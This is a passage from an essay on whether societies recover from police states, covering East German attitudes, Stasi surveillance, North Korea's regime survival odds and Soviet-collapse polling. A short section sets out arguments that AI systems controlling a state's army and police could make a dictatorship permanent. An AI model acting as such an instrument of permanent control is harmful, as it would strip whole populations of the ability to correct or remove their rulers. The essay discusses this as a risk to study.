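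Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mainly wanted to know whether living under communism had changed what people wanted from government. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that returns to the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill or old, when they need care, and when they have families. They counted the answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision. They compared people who had lived in East Germany before reunification, wherever they lived by then, with West Germans who were similar in age, income, education, occupation and family circumstances.

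In 1997 East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by between 2.3 and 6.9 points. At that rate it would disappear between 11 and 35 years after 1997, or roughly 20 to 40 years after reunification. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln put this at one to two generations in the version they published in 2007.

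The estimate extends a straight line through two points, which Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln call a strict assumption. The estimate turned out to be too optimistic. When interviewers asked the same questions again in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more, and the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on the question about unemployment. People born to East German parents in the 1990s, after the regime had ended, also tended to expect more of the state than other Germans their age, although the difference was clear on only two of the five questions.

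Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln concluded that two-thirds of the convergence between 1997 and 2002 came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older East Germans dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. They based this on the people who had answered in both years, among whom the change was about a third smaller than in the full sample. The older East Germans had started much further from Western opinion. Those born in 1930 or earlier were between 21 and 49 percentage points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of the same age, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

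About a third of this "recovery", then, occurred because the people furthest from the average had died, not because anyone had recovered. After 2002, this kind of turnover accounted for most of the little convergence there was. A statistic for a whole society can't show whether people got over their past or died before they did.

The gap may not have been an injury at all. Wanting the state to support the unemployed is a respectable political opinion, held by many people who have never lived under a dictatorship. East Germans might have held it because they had grown used to a state that provided everything, in which case it resembles an adaptive preference. They might also have held it because they were poorer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the money flowing to poorer states explained about a quarter of the difference. Or East Germans might have seen that their social security system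 worked well in some respects and wanted to keep it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that West Germans should then have wanted it too, unless they lacked the East Germans' information about it. But West Germans had never lived under the system, so they did lack some of that information.

West Germans' support for the state rose on three of the five questions between 1997 and 2002, and by 2017 it had risen on all five. If the gap had closed entirely because West Germans had adopted the East German view, the figures would show full convergence, but it would be strange to say that the East had recovered. The size of the gap shows how long the regime's influence lasted, but working out how long the harm lasted also requires a judgement about welfare states.

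### Differences older than the regime

The regime may not have caused all of the gap either. Becker and colleagues object to treating the division of Germany as a natural experiment, in which similar people happen to end up in two groups that are treated differently. Allied planners agreed on the border in 1944 and drew it along the old boundaries of German states and provinces, and the regions on each side already differed.

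In 1925, blue-collar workers made up 35.6% of the labour force in the counties that would become West Germany, and 11.8 percentage points more in the future East. In the national election of December 1924, the Communist Party won 5% of the vote in the future West and almost twice that in the future East. The left-wing parties together won 25.4% in the West and 40.6% in the East. Self-employment was lower in the East decades before a communist government discouraged it. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently, and the fifth of East Germany's population that left before 1961 probably included many of those who most disliked the regime's politics.

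Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated part of this. They noted that average incomes in the two regions were almost identical before the war, and that in the 1898 election the West, if anything, leaned more towards state intervention. On political opinion, Becker and colleagues' county figures deserve more weight, because they are more detailed and come from an election 26 years closer to the division. But a fixed regional difference can't explain why the same individuals changed their minds between 1997 and 2002. The regime very likely did change what people wanted from government, though by less than the full difference between East and West.

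If the two regions already differed in 1925, complete convergence is also the wrong test of full recovery, because East Germany could regain everything the police state took from it and still vote differently from Bavaria.

### Informers, trust and pay

One way round this problem is to compare East Germans with each other. Lichter and colleagues did this using differences in Stasi surveillance between districts. East Germany had fifteen districts, each divided into counties, and the districts could not make laws. But the Stasi was less centralised than the rest of the state, so its district offices could decide how to watch their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. In the 1980s, "operative" informers, who did the actual spying, made up 0.38% of the population on average, ranging from 0.12% in one county to 1.03% in another.

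The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, so a simple comparison of counties could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which should be alike in most respects but answered to different Stasi offices. They used only the part of the difference in informers that they could predict from the average in the rest of each district. This removes the influence of anything peculiar to a single county, such as a rebellious factory. They assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989 and followed them until 2010, even if they moved away.

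An average East German county of 50,000 people had about 190 operative informers. A neighbouring county of the same size with 260 would be about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies) above that. Lichter and colleagues estimate that people from the more heavily watched county would earn about 84 euros a month less, roughly the effect of 0.6 fewer years of school. They would also spend 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed and be 4.5 points less likely to say that they intended to vote. Their trust in strangers would be lower by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small difference for any one person.

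These figures come from the 2019 working paper; Lichter and colleagues draw the same conclusions in the version they published in 2021.

The losses began at different times. People in the heavily watched counties were already less likely to vote in the 1990 elections and less interested in politics in the first years after reunification. Since people could not apply to read their files until 1992, Lichter and colleagues infer that the surveillance itself did the damage, rather than the later discovery of its extent. The effects on pay and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s, remained fairly stable for some years, and had weakened but not disappeared by the late 2000s. Lichter and colleagues think that lost trust began to reduce incomes once people had to earn a living in a market economy, where they often have to rely on strangers, so part of this harm would have begun after the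 Stasi was dissolved.

The result depends heavily on the method. Across all East German counties, people from places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship turned negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties, and two of their other seven measures also changed sign. They suggest that the Stasi put more informers in places where trust and economic prospects were already good, which would hide the damage in a simple comparison. As a check, they tested whether informer density in the 1980s predicted differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, such as in turnout and unemployment, and found that it did not. This makes the explanation believable, though someone who distrusts elaborate statistics may still want to see it confirmed elsewhere.

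The estimates also compare counties with more surveillance to counties with less. Every county had informers, so nobody knows how much better off East Germans would have been without them.

The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. Lichter and colleagues included only people who were under 65 in 1990, because they wanted to follow them through working life. This is a sensible way to study wages, but it leaves out everyone born before about 1925. These people had spent their whole working lives under the regime or its predecessors, and a study of pay after 1990 cannot measure what they had lost.

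Persecution can mark a place long after its victims have died. In *The long-run effects of religious persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) collected records of more than 67,000 trials that the Spanish Inquisition held between 1480 and 1820. Spanish municipalities where the Inquisition was more active are poorer today, and their inhabitants have less schooling and trust other people less. The pattern remained after the economists controlled for how religious and wealthy the places had been in the past, although such controls may not catch everything over five centuries.

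If the effect is real, two hundred years was not long enough for these towns to recover fully. But everyone the Inquisition tried has been dead for more than a century, and it is difficult to name anyone now alive who is worse off than they would have been, because without the Inquisition different people would have met and had different children. The loss belongs to the town, or to all the people who have lived there, taken together.

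### Two birth years

The table gives the age that a woman born in East Germany in 1915 and a man born there in 1975 would turn in the year of each event.

| Year | Event | Woman born in 1915 | Man born in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Hitler takes power | 18 | |
| 1949 | East Germany founded | 34 | |
| 1961 | Berlin Wall built | 46 | |
| 1990 | Reunification | 75 | 15 |
| 2010 | Attitudes converge, on Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's shortest estimate | 95 | 35 |
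| 2030 | Attitudes converge, on their longest estimate | 115 | 55 |

The woman became an adult in the year that Germany stopped being a democracy. If she lived to 85, she had 67 years of adult life: 12 under the Nazis, 4 under Soviet occupation, 41 in East Germany and 10 in freedom, starting when she was 75. A woman of the same age in Hanover, West Germany, also spent her first 16 adult years without democracy, but she lived in one for the other 51. By that comparison, the East German regime took about 80% of the free adult years the first woman could still have had, or all of them if she died in 1985.

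The man was not free for part of his childhood, and the studies suggest he may trust strangers a little less than he otherwise would. But he could choose what to study and where to live, and he has never had to vote in an election with only one possible result. The country as a whole recovers as people like him replace people like her.

### Whether his gain repairs her loss

Whether the man's freedom makes up for what the woman lost depends on an argument John Rawls made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is often rational for one person to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when someone sits through years of dull training to become a doctor. Rawls thought that utilitarians, who judge actions and institutions by the total welfare they produce, treat a whole society as if it were one such person, letting gains to some people outweigh losses to others. He objected that this "does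 not take seriously the distinction between persons". The doctor who sat through the training also gets the career, but when the loss and the gain fall on different people, there is no one for whom the gain made the loss worthwhile.

Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He denied that there is any social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own later good. There are only individual people with their own lives, and someone who gives something up for others does not get it back when they benefit.

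Rawls was arguing about the principles that should govern a society's institutions, and Nozick about what people may do to each other. Neither was trying to define a catastrophe, but their point applies to the sentence "East Germany recovered", which makes it sound as if one person suffered for forty-one years and then got better. The woman who suffered and the man who is well now are different people.

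A utilitarian can accept all of this, because her view doesn't require that the man's freedom compensate the woman. She claims only that a history with his freedom is better than one without it, and that we should compare histories by adding up how well everyone's life goes. This is a fair reply, because a total can rise without anyone getting back what they lost. An expected-value definition of catastrophe can work the same way, unless its value function gives extra weight to the people who fare worst. But the utilitarian can then no longer use "recovery" in its ordinary sense. A person who recovers from an illness is the same person who was ill, whereas on her account only the total fell and rose again.

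Derek Parfit questioned whether the boundary between two lives is as important as Rawls and Nozick supposed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, and that these connections can weaken. If he is right, the boundary between the woman's life and the man's matters somewhat less, which makes it easier to justify adding up welfare across people. But the difference between the woman at 25 and the woman at 75 matters more. She may share so little with her younger self that her ten free years are a poor repayment even for her own lost ones.

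A stronger reason to think the woman got something back is that people want things for others as well as for themselves. Suppose that all through the 1960s and 1970s she most wanted her grandchildren to grow up in a free country. If harm is the frustration of what a person values, the events of 1989 gave her part of what she had been denied. This would not conflict with Rawls or Nozick, because she herself benefits. But it depends on what she wanted, and a neighbour who had only wanted to see Paris while she could still walk would have got nothing from the same events.

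If the woman died in 1985, the answer is less clear. Some philosophers think that a person's life can go better because something she hoped for comes true after her death. Others think that nothing can benefit a person who no longer exists, so the fall of the Wall four years later could not have reduced her loss. The first view also implies that the fall of the Wall harmed a loyal party member of the same age who had spent her life building socialism and died in the same year, which not everyone who finds that view comforting will welcome.

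## North Korea: a police state that has outlasted a human lifetime

Economists could measure how East Germany recovered because its police state had ended, but North Korea's still exists. Kim Il Sung, a former guerrilla whom the Soviet occupation authorities had put in charge of the northern half of Korea, proclaimed the Democratic People's Republic of Korea in September 1948, and 78 years later his grandson rules it. The regime has lasted about four years longer than communist rule in Russia, and somewhat longer than the average North Korean lives. Someone who was eighteen when it began would now be ninety-six, and has probably never lived in a free country, since she would have grown up under Japanese colonial rule.

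Nobody knows whether North Korea will recover, or when, so we can only estimate the chances.

Kim Il Sung ruled until he died in 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il ruled until he died in December 2011. Kim Jong Il's son Kim Jong Un, the present ruler, then took over. People who later escaped told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that they had felt some hope at first, and in April 2012 the new leader promised that citizens would not have to "tighten their belts" again. Purges began the following year. By the end of the 2010s, according to OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), the government controlled people's lives more completely than it had for decades.

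### Status by birth

The government sorts its citizens by songbun, a political status that depends largely on what their parents and grandparents did. Historians usually describe three broad classes: "core", "wavering" and "hostile". According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014), songbun used to be the main factor in where people lived, what work they did, whether they could attend university, how much food they received and even whom they might marry. The hostile class included Koreans whom the government had abducted from the South or refused to let return to Japan. The government sent them to mines and remote farms, and many were probably among the first to die in the famine of the 1990s.

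Money has since weakened the system a little, because people with foreign currency can buy some of what they couldn't otherwise get because of their status. The government denies that songbun exists, but people interviewed by OHCHR described discrimination based on it as pervasive throughout the decade to 2025.

In East Germany, younger people suffered less lasting damage because they had spent less time under the regime. In North Korea, songbun makes it harder for the damage to fade with each generation, because children inherit their family's political status. A child born this year may inherit the status her great-grandfather was given for owning land in the 1940s. The authorities have also sent whole families to prison camps for one relative's offence, sometimes to the third generation, though they seem to do this less than they once did.

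The regime also treats North Koreans differently according to their songbun, so it is misleading to discuss its effects on them as one group. The government reserves Pyongyang, the capital, for people it trusts, and gives them better food and housing. A loyal official there and a miner from a family classed as hostile live under the same regime, but the official may have more to lose from its fall than from its survival.

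### What the UN investigators found

The Human Rights Council set up its commission of inquiry in 2013. North Korea refused to let the commissioners in, so they held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. They and their staff also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews. They accepted a finding if they had "reasonable grounds" for it, which is enough to justify a criminal investigation but not a conviction.

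On that standard, the UN Human Rights Council's commissioners found that the state had committed crimes against humanity, including extermination, enslavement, torture, rape, forced abortion and knowingly causing prolonged starvation, under policies set at its highest level. They estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and that hundreds of thousands had died in such camps over five decades. They also held the leadership responsible for at least hundreds of thousands of deaths from hunger. The state knew food was running short well before it first appealed for aid in 1995. It then obstructed deliveries and kept it a crime to travel or trade in search of food.

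OHCHR reviewed the decade that followed, using interviews with 314 people who had left the country. It found that at least four political prison camps were still operating and that the overall situation had not improved and in many respects had worsened. At least six new laws extended the death penalty, which now covers sharing foreign films and music. Some conditions improved. Former detainees reported slightly less violence from guards, and people with disabilities, whom the authorities used to expel from the cities, can now live in Pyongyang. In March 2026 Elizabeth Salmón, the UN's special rapporteur on North Korea, endorsed the overall judgement. KEI's *North Korea’s Human Rights Record Worsens as UN Pushes for Concrete Benchmarks* (2026) reports that she described longer border fences, a policy of shooting people who try to leave, and a 2025 law that lets the government assign citizens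 to workplaces.

Nearly all of this is testimony from people who left, and they are unlikely to be typical of those who stayed. Satellite images confirm that the camps exist but cannot show what most North Koreans think. The evidence is also getting scarcer. More than a thousand escapees a year reached South Korea before the pandemic. Far fewer arrive now, and many of them left the North years earlier. OHCHR's interviewees, especially the young ones, expressed a strong desire for change, but it is hard to know how many people inside the country share it, since anyone who does has good reason to hide it.

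How much North Koreans have lost under the regime also depends on what their lives are compared with. South Korea is the closest guide to the lives they might have had, but it was itself under authoritarian rule for most of the period before 1987. By this comparison, a North Korean who died in 1985 had lost fewer years of political freedom than an East German who died that year, though she may have suffered far more hunger and fear. South Korea has since become rich and democratic, so North Koreans now lose more with each additional year under the regime than they did in 1985.

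### What has kept the regime in power

The regime has lasted partly because its police try to prevent opposition from forming. They arrest political suspects without telling their families where they are, and execute some offenders in public. The commission concluded that both practices are meant to frighten everyone else. All citizens must join an association run by the ruling party and attend weekly self-criticism sessions. The state also rewards informers and requires a permit for travel to another province, so someone who privately hates the regime will have trouble finding out whether anyone else does.

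The state has also used food to control people. The commission found that the state fed the people it considered essential to its survival before those it considered expendable. During the famine many women began trading in informal markets, which made families less dependent on the state. The government tolerated the markets for years, but in 2020 it began restricting private trade, and it has since made itself the country's main seller of grain and medicine.

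Other countries have mattered as much to the regime's survival as anything inside North Korea. In October 1950, four months after Kim Il Sung invaded the South, a UN force led by the United States captured Pyongyang, and the regime survived only because China sent an army. China still sends back North Koreans who cross its border illegally. Since 2023 there have been reports of North Korean weapons going to Russia for its war in Ukraine, and in 2025 North Korea confirmed that it had sent soldiers as well.

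The regime has also transferred power twice within one family. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each of these factors contributed to its survival, and it might still have survived even if one of them had been missing.

### How long autocracies last

Comparing North Korea with other autocracies is a better way to judge whether it is unusual. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, list the autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group the leaders come from and who influences them, so a regime can outlive its ruler. By this definition, Iran had one autocratic regime under its last two shahs and has had another since 1979, and North Korea has had one regime under three Kims.

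The list contains 280 regimes and 4,587 country-years (one country-year is one country observed for one year). In an average year, less than about 6% of existing regimes ended. The rate would have been about 6% if all 280 had ended by 2010, but some had not.

A regime with a steady 6% chance of falling each year would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 78 years. But among 280 such regimes, we would expect about two to last that long by luck alone. People write about North Korea's regime because it survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of unusual strength than it looks.

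Surviving two changes of leader is even less remarkable. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also brought down the regime. At that rate, the Kim regime would have had about a 30% chance of surviving both. Its odds were probably better, because the 45% includes coups and revolutions. *When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) found that regimes usually survive when a ruler dies in office.

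All these figures depend on what counts as the end of a regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and counts smaller changes of rules as endings. For instance, it divides the last shah's reign at the 1953 coup because the coup removed an elected prime minister who had held real power. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, it counts 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 487, including democracies. An estimate of how often regimes end could therefore nearly double even if researchers agreed about what happened.

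A regime can also end without the country recovering. More than half the autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues' preliminary evidence suggests that democracy is less likely to follow if the dictator had wide personal power, if opponents forced the regime out, or if it ended in violence. North Korea's ruler has wide personal power. But the country, like East Germany, has a rich, democratic neighbour that speaks the same language. The income gap is much wider than it was in Germany, though, and the North abandoned its official goal of reunification in 2024.

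### The annual chance of collapse

Suppose a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing in each year it is in power. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the average wait for its collapse is 1/*h* years. The table gives the results for four values of *h*. The highest is the rough upper limit from Geddes and colleagues' data, and the others are illustrative.

| Annual chance of collapse | Average wait | Falls within 10 years | Falls within 60 years | Falls within 1,000 years |
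|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 years | 46% | 98% | Almost certain |
| 2% | 50 years | 18% | 70% | Almost certain |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 5% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

An eighteen-year-old who will live to seventy-eight will probably see the regime end if its chance of falling is 2% a year. At 0.5% a year, she probably won't, even though the regime is almost certain to fall within a thousand years. At 0.01% a year, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, and it begins to make sense to speak of lock-in.

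The shortest period in the table matters most to families divided by the Korean War. South Korea keeps a register of people with relatives in the North. Of the 134,291 people on it, 97,350 had died by the time of OHCHR's review, and more than 65% of the rest were over eighty. The last reunions took place in 2018. If someone on the register has ten years left and can see her brother only if the regime falls, her chance is 18% at the 2% rate and 5% at the 0.5% rate. The regime could also allow reunions again at any time, so seeing him doesn't strictly depend on its collapse.

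The end of the regime may not bring freedom either. At the 2% rate, the eighteen-year-old has a 70% chance of outliving the regime. If there is an even chance that another autocracy replaces it, her chance of seeing democracy directly replace it is 35%.

### Whether the risk stays the same

The North Korean regime's chance of collapse has varied over time, so a constant annual chance is a convenient but inaccurate assumption. The regime was in more danger in October 1950, when it had lost its capital, than in October 1960. It was probably also in more danger in the mid-1990s, when it had lost its founder and Soviet support and people were starving.

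Djuve and colleagues found that regime breakdowns have come in waves and were especially frequent from the First World War until shortly after the Cold War. Regimes were more likely to break down when incomes were low, when the economy was shrinking, or when they mixed democratic and autocratic features rather than being fully one or the other. North Korea's thorough repression should therefore make it stable, although its poverty should make it fragile. Its government may have been so reluctant to reform because a slightly freer North Korea might be less secure than either the present one or a full democracy.

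The risk may also change with a regime's age. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that the longer dictators have held office, the less likely they are to lose power in a coup. This finding concerns rulers rather than regimes. Old regimes could look safer than young ones even if no regime became stronger, because the weak ones fall first.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of a thousand new regimes, 900 are fragile, with a 6% chance of falling each year, and 100 are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance. In the first year, about 5.5% of them fall. After 78 years, only about 75 are left, and about 68 of those are sturdy. The survivors now fall at about 1% a year, although no regime's own risk has changed. Someone with sixty years left to live would have about a one-in-three chance of outliving a 78-year-old regime, compared with about nine in ten for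 a new one.

The regime's age is therefore bad news for a North Korean, because it is evidence that she lives under one of the sturdy regimes. But this does not mean the risk of collapse will keep falling towards zero. In the example, 0.5% of the sturdy regimes still fall each year, however old they are. A regime could last indefinitely only if the causes that bring down even sturdy regimes disappeared.

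### Succession and freer rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether that could happen. In extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were mercifully short. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He argued that if future dictators could learn to avoid such endings, totalitarianism would be one of the most important global catastrophic risks.

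In his explanation, a totalitarian regime has to find successors who believe in it as firmly as its founders did. But as long as freer countries exist, it also has to let some of its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. These future leaders may lose faith in the system when they learn how people live elsewhere.

North Korea is an awkward case for this argument. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he has tightened control. Seeing a freer country may have taught him how much he would lose if North Korea became like it. His government has also accepted falling behind economically, while spending almost 16% of its budget on the military by its own figures and building nuclear weapons that deter attack. Caplan could reply that North Korea is small, has had powerful protectors, and is too poor to conquer other countries.

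Many freer rivals remain, though fewer than before. V-Dem, a research institute that rates how democratic countries are, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024 in its *Democracy Report 2025*. Autocracies were in the majority for the first time in more than twenty years.

A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders would have nothing to compare it with. Caplan therefore considered any movement towards world government the main political danger. The main technological danger, he thought, was anything that helped with succession. Life extension is one example, since a ruler who did not age would not need an heir. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* mentions that Kim Il Sung paid for research into longevity and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Caplan also suggested, in a passage he quoted on Econlib,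 that a regime might use genetic tests to identify likely dissenters before they had sceptical thoughts.

He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, an estimate he repeated on Econlib in 2008. He admitted that it involved guesswork. The probability is unconditional, so it already allows for the chance that no such government emerges. It would fit, for example, a 10% chance that one emerges and a 50% chance that it then lasts a thousand years. If the regime's annual risk of ending is constant, a 50% chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 0.07%, roughly a seventh of the rate for the sturdy regimes above.

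Caplan added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. Someone who expects to live another forty years can sensibly worry very little about a danger spread over a thousand years and still think humanity should take it seriously.

### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours identifies three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes so far: external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. It argues that advanced AI might counter all three. AI could give one state a decisive military lead and help it detect resistance movements before they grow. After the dictator's death, an AI system that controlled the army and the police could go on pursuing his goals.

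The fullest version of this argument is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors interpret old instructions differently. Digital information can be copied exactly, and a system can find and repair errors by comparing copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems as capable as people could therefore preserve detailed goals and pursue them for millions of years, if nothing outside it were strong enough to interfere. If a new situation made the goals hard to interpret, the institution could consult stored copies of the original systems. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that such institutions, along with much longer lifespans, could make the effects of decisions made this century permanent. On these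 accounts, a regime like the one in Greaves's Secret lock-in is technically possible.

80,000 Hours considers a lasting global police state unlikely because a regime would have to emerge, dominate most of the world and then entrench itself, and no state has come close to the second step. New technology could help resistance movements as well as governments, and other countries have strong reasons to stop anyone who tries. 80,000 Hours estimates a 5% chance that a dictator who could attempt this would succeed, and an overall chance below 1% over roughly the next century. Caplan's estimate of 5% over ten centuries is close to this, at about 0.5% per century, although the two estimates describe somewhat different events and neither rests on much data.

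A dictator would also have to trust the system. Kim Jong Un has purged senior officials who might have become rivals, and an AI system that could command the army after his death could probably command it before. He would have to either give it control while he was alive to test it, or rely on it without a proper test. A dictator near the end of his life might take the risk anyway, so the need for trust is a reason to expect fewer attempts rather than none.

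If we again assume that humanity has ten thousand years left and that a year under a world police state is worth nothing, a regime with a 0.5% annual chance of collapse would deprive humanity of about 200 years on average, or 2% of its future. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01%, the average loss would rise to about 63%. The takeover would then be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's inequality with α at 0.5, even though the regime would also have a 63% chance of falling before the ten thousand years were over.

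Even someone convinced by the argument for permanence should allow that it may be mistaken. If she is 90% sure that the regime can never fall, and thinks its annual chance of collapse is 0.5% if she is wrong, she should give it about a 10% chance of falling within a thousand years. A subject with sixty years to live has less than a 3% chance of seeing it fall.

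## The Soviet Union: disagreement over whether the regime or its end was the disaster

North Koreans can't safely tell a pollster whether they would welcome the end of their regime. The Soviet regime ended in 1991, and the Levada Center, a Russian pollster that the government has labelled a "foreign agent", has asked Russians in most years since whether they regret the collapse of the Soviet Union. In all but one of its surveys between 1992 and 2018, more than half said yes. Many other people, including some Russians, think the disaster was the Soviet state itself. Since the regime has already fallen, this disagreement isn't about how likely it is to fall.

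### Two verdicts about different events

The case against the Soviet state rests mainly on what it did under Joseph Stalin, who ruled from the late 1920s until he died in 1953. In *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-war Years* (1993), J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov used secret police records and found about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that the famine of the early 1930s, when the government was seizing grain from the countryside, killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people. Anne Applebaum estimates in *Gulag* (2003) that about 18 million people passed through the labour camps and colonies.

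Vladimir Putin gave the best-known statement of the opposite verdict in his annual address to parliament on 25 April 2005. The Kremlin's English text reads "the collapse of the Soviet Union was a major geopolitical disaster of the century". The Washington Times (2005) translated the phrase as "the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century", and RFE/RL (2005) as "the biggest". The Russian allows both readings, because *krupneishaya* is a superlative that can also mean "very large", and Russian has no articles to distinguish "the greatest" from "a great". Only in the stronger translation does Putin rank the 1991 collapse above the Second World War, which killed about 27 million Soviet citizens.

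Putin's reasons concerned people as well as the state. He said that tens of millions of "our citizens and countrymen" (RFE/RL's translation) had found themselves outside Russia's borders, and he spoke of devalued savings and mass poverty. In *Russian President Putin Delivers State of the Nation Address* (Putin, 2005), he also called the development of Russia "as a free and democratic state" his main political task, so he was not, at least in that speech, calling for a return to Soviet rule.

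RFE/RL reported that some Western publications replied that the real catastrophe was the rise of the Soviet Union. That contradicts Putin if he meant that the collapse was the greatest catastrophe of the century, but not necessarily if he meant that it was a major one, because Stalin's terror and the events of 1991 could both be catastrophes. Those two judgements conflict only if the Soviet Union had to end for the police state to end. By 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had released most political prisoners, relaxed censorship and given up the Communist Party's legal monopoly on power. That March he held a referendum on keeping the Union as a renewed federation that would guarantee individual rights, and 76.4% of voters supported it, according to Kommersant's *ВЦИОМ* (2026). Six of the fifteen republics, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, refused to organise the vote.

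Someone who regrets the collapse may therefore regret that this reformed Union never came into being. Nobody knows whether it would have stayed free. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Gorbachev, and they might have reversed his reforms if they had succeeded.

### What Russians lost in the 1990s

Official figures show that Russia's economy shrank by about 40% between 1990 and 1998. Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued in *A Normal Country* (2005) that these figures exaggerate the fall, partly because Soviet output had included weapons and shoddy goods that nobody would have chosen to buy. The loss of savings is harder to dispute. Prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, so money that a family left in the bank could buy only about 4% as much at the end of the year as at the start, before interest.

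Many people also died early. Francis Notzon and colleagues (1998), in *Causes of Declining Life Expectancy in Russia*, found that men's life expectancy fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994, and women's from 74.4 to 71.2. Life expectancy in a given year is how long newborns would live on average if that year's death rates never changed, so the fall doesn't mean that every man lost six years. Most of it came from deaths between the ages of 25 and 64. Men's life expectancy did not return to its 1990 level until about 2011. Tamara Men and colleagues estimated in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in the decade from 1992 than would have at the 1991 rates.

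It is less clear how many of these deaths the collapse caused. Gorbachev sharply restricted alcohol sales between 1985 and 1988, and men's life expectancy rose from about 62 years in 1984 to nearly 65 in 1987. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller concluded in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2013) that the end of this campaign explains a large share of the later deaths, because heavy drinkers whom it had kept alive died a few years later instead. Other researchers put more of the blame on how quickly the government sold off state companies, which put many men out of work. The size of the decline also depends on the starting year, since men's life expectancy in 1994 was about seven years lower than in 1987 but only about four years lower than in 1984.

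### What people told pollsters

In November 2018, Levada asked 1,600 adults across Russia, in their homes, "Do you regret the collapse of the USSR?" and 66% said yes, the same share as in March 1992. The figure peaked at 75% in December 2000, two years after a financial crash, and fell to 49% by December 2012, after a decade in which most Russians grew richer. The latest available Levada figure, reported by Window on Eurasia (2022), was 63% in late 2021. Other pollsters have found slightly less regret since then. The state-owned VTsIOM found 57% in a telephone poll in February 2026, Kommersant reported. In June 2026, the pollster FOM found that 54% regretted the collapse and 24% did not, according to the news report *Ностальгия* ("Nostalgia"). Some of these differences may come from the pollsters' methods.

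Few Russians still see 1991 as a liberation. Levada Center's *События августа 1991 года в общественном мнении 35 лет спустя* (2026), on how Russians see the failed coup of August 1991, reports that 6% call those events the victory of a democratic revolution. About four in ten call them a tragedy with ruinous consequences, and almost as many see just a power struggle among leaders.

Regretting the collapse does not always mean wanting the old system back. In FOM's *Россия*, 46% said they would like the Soviet Union recreated and 32% said they would not. In *Структура и воспроизводство памяти о Советском Союзе в российском общественном мнении*, a Levada study of how Russians remember the Soviet Union, Pipiya (2020) found that most of those who romanticised the Soviet past did not want to restore its system.

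Opinion varies far more between countries. In 2015 and 2016 Pew Research Center asked people in several former Soviet republics whether the break-up had been good or bad. In Russia 69% called it bad, as did about seven in ten or more in Armenia and Moldova and 54% in Belarus. In each of the three Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had annexed by force, three in ten or fewer did. In 2013 Gallup asked people in eleven former republics whether the break-up had done their country more harm or good. The most favourable answers came from Turkmenistan, where 62% said it had been a benefit and 8% a harm. Turkmenistan was one of the world's most repressive states, so it is hard to know how freely people there answered.

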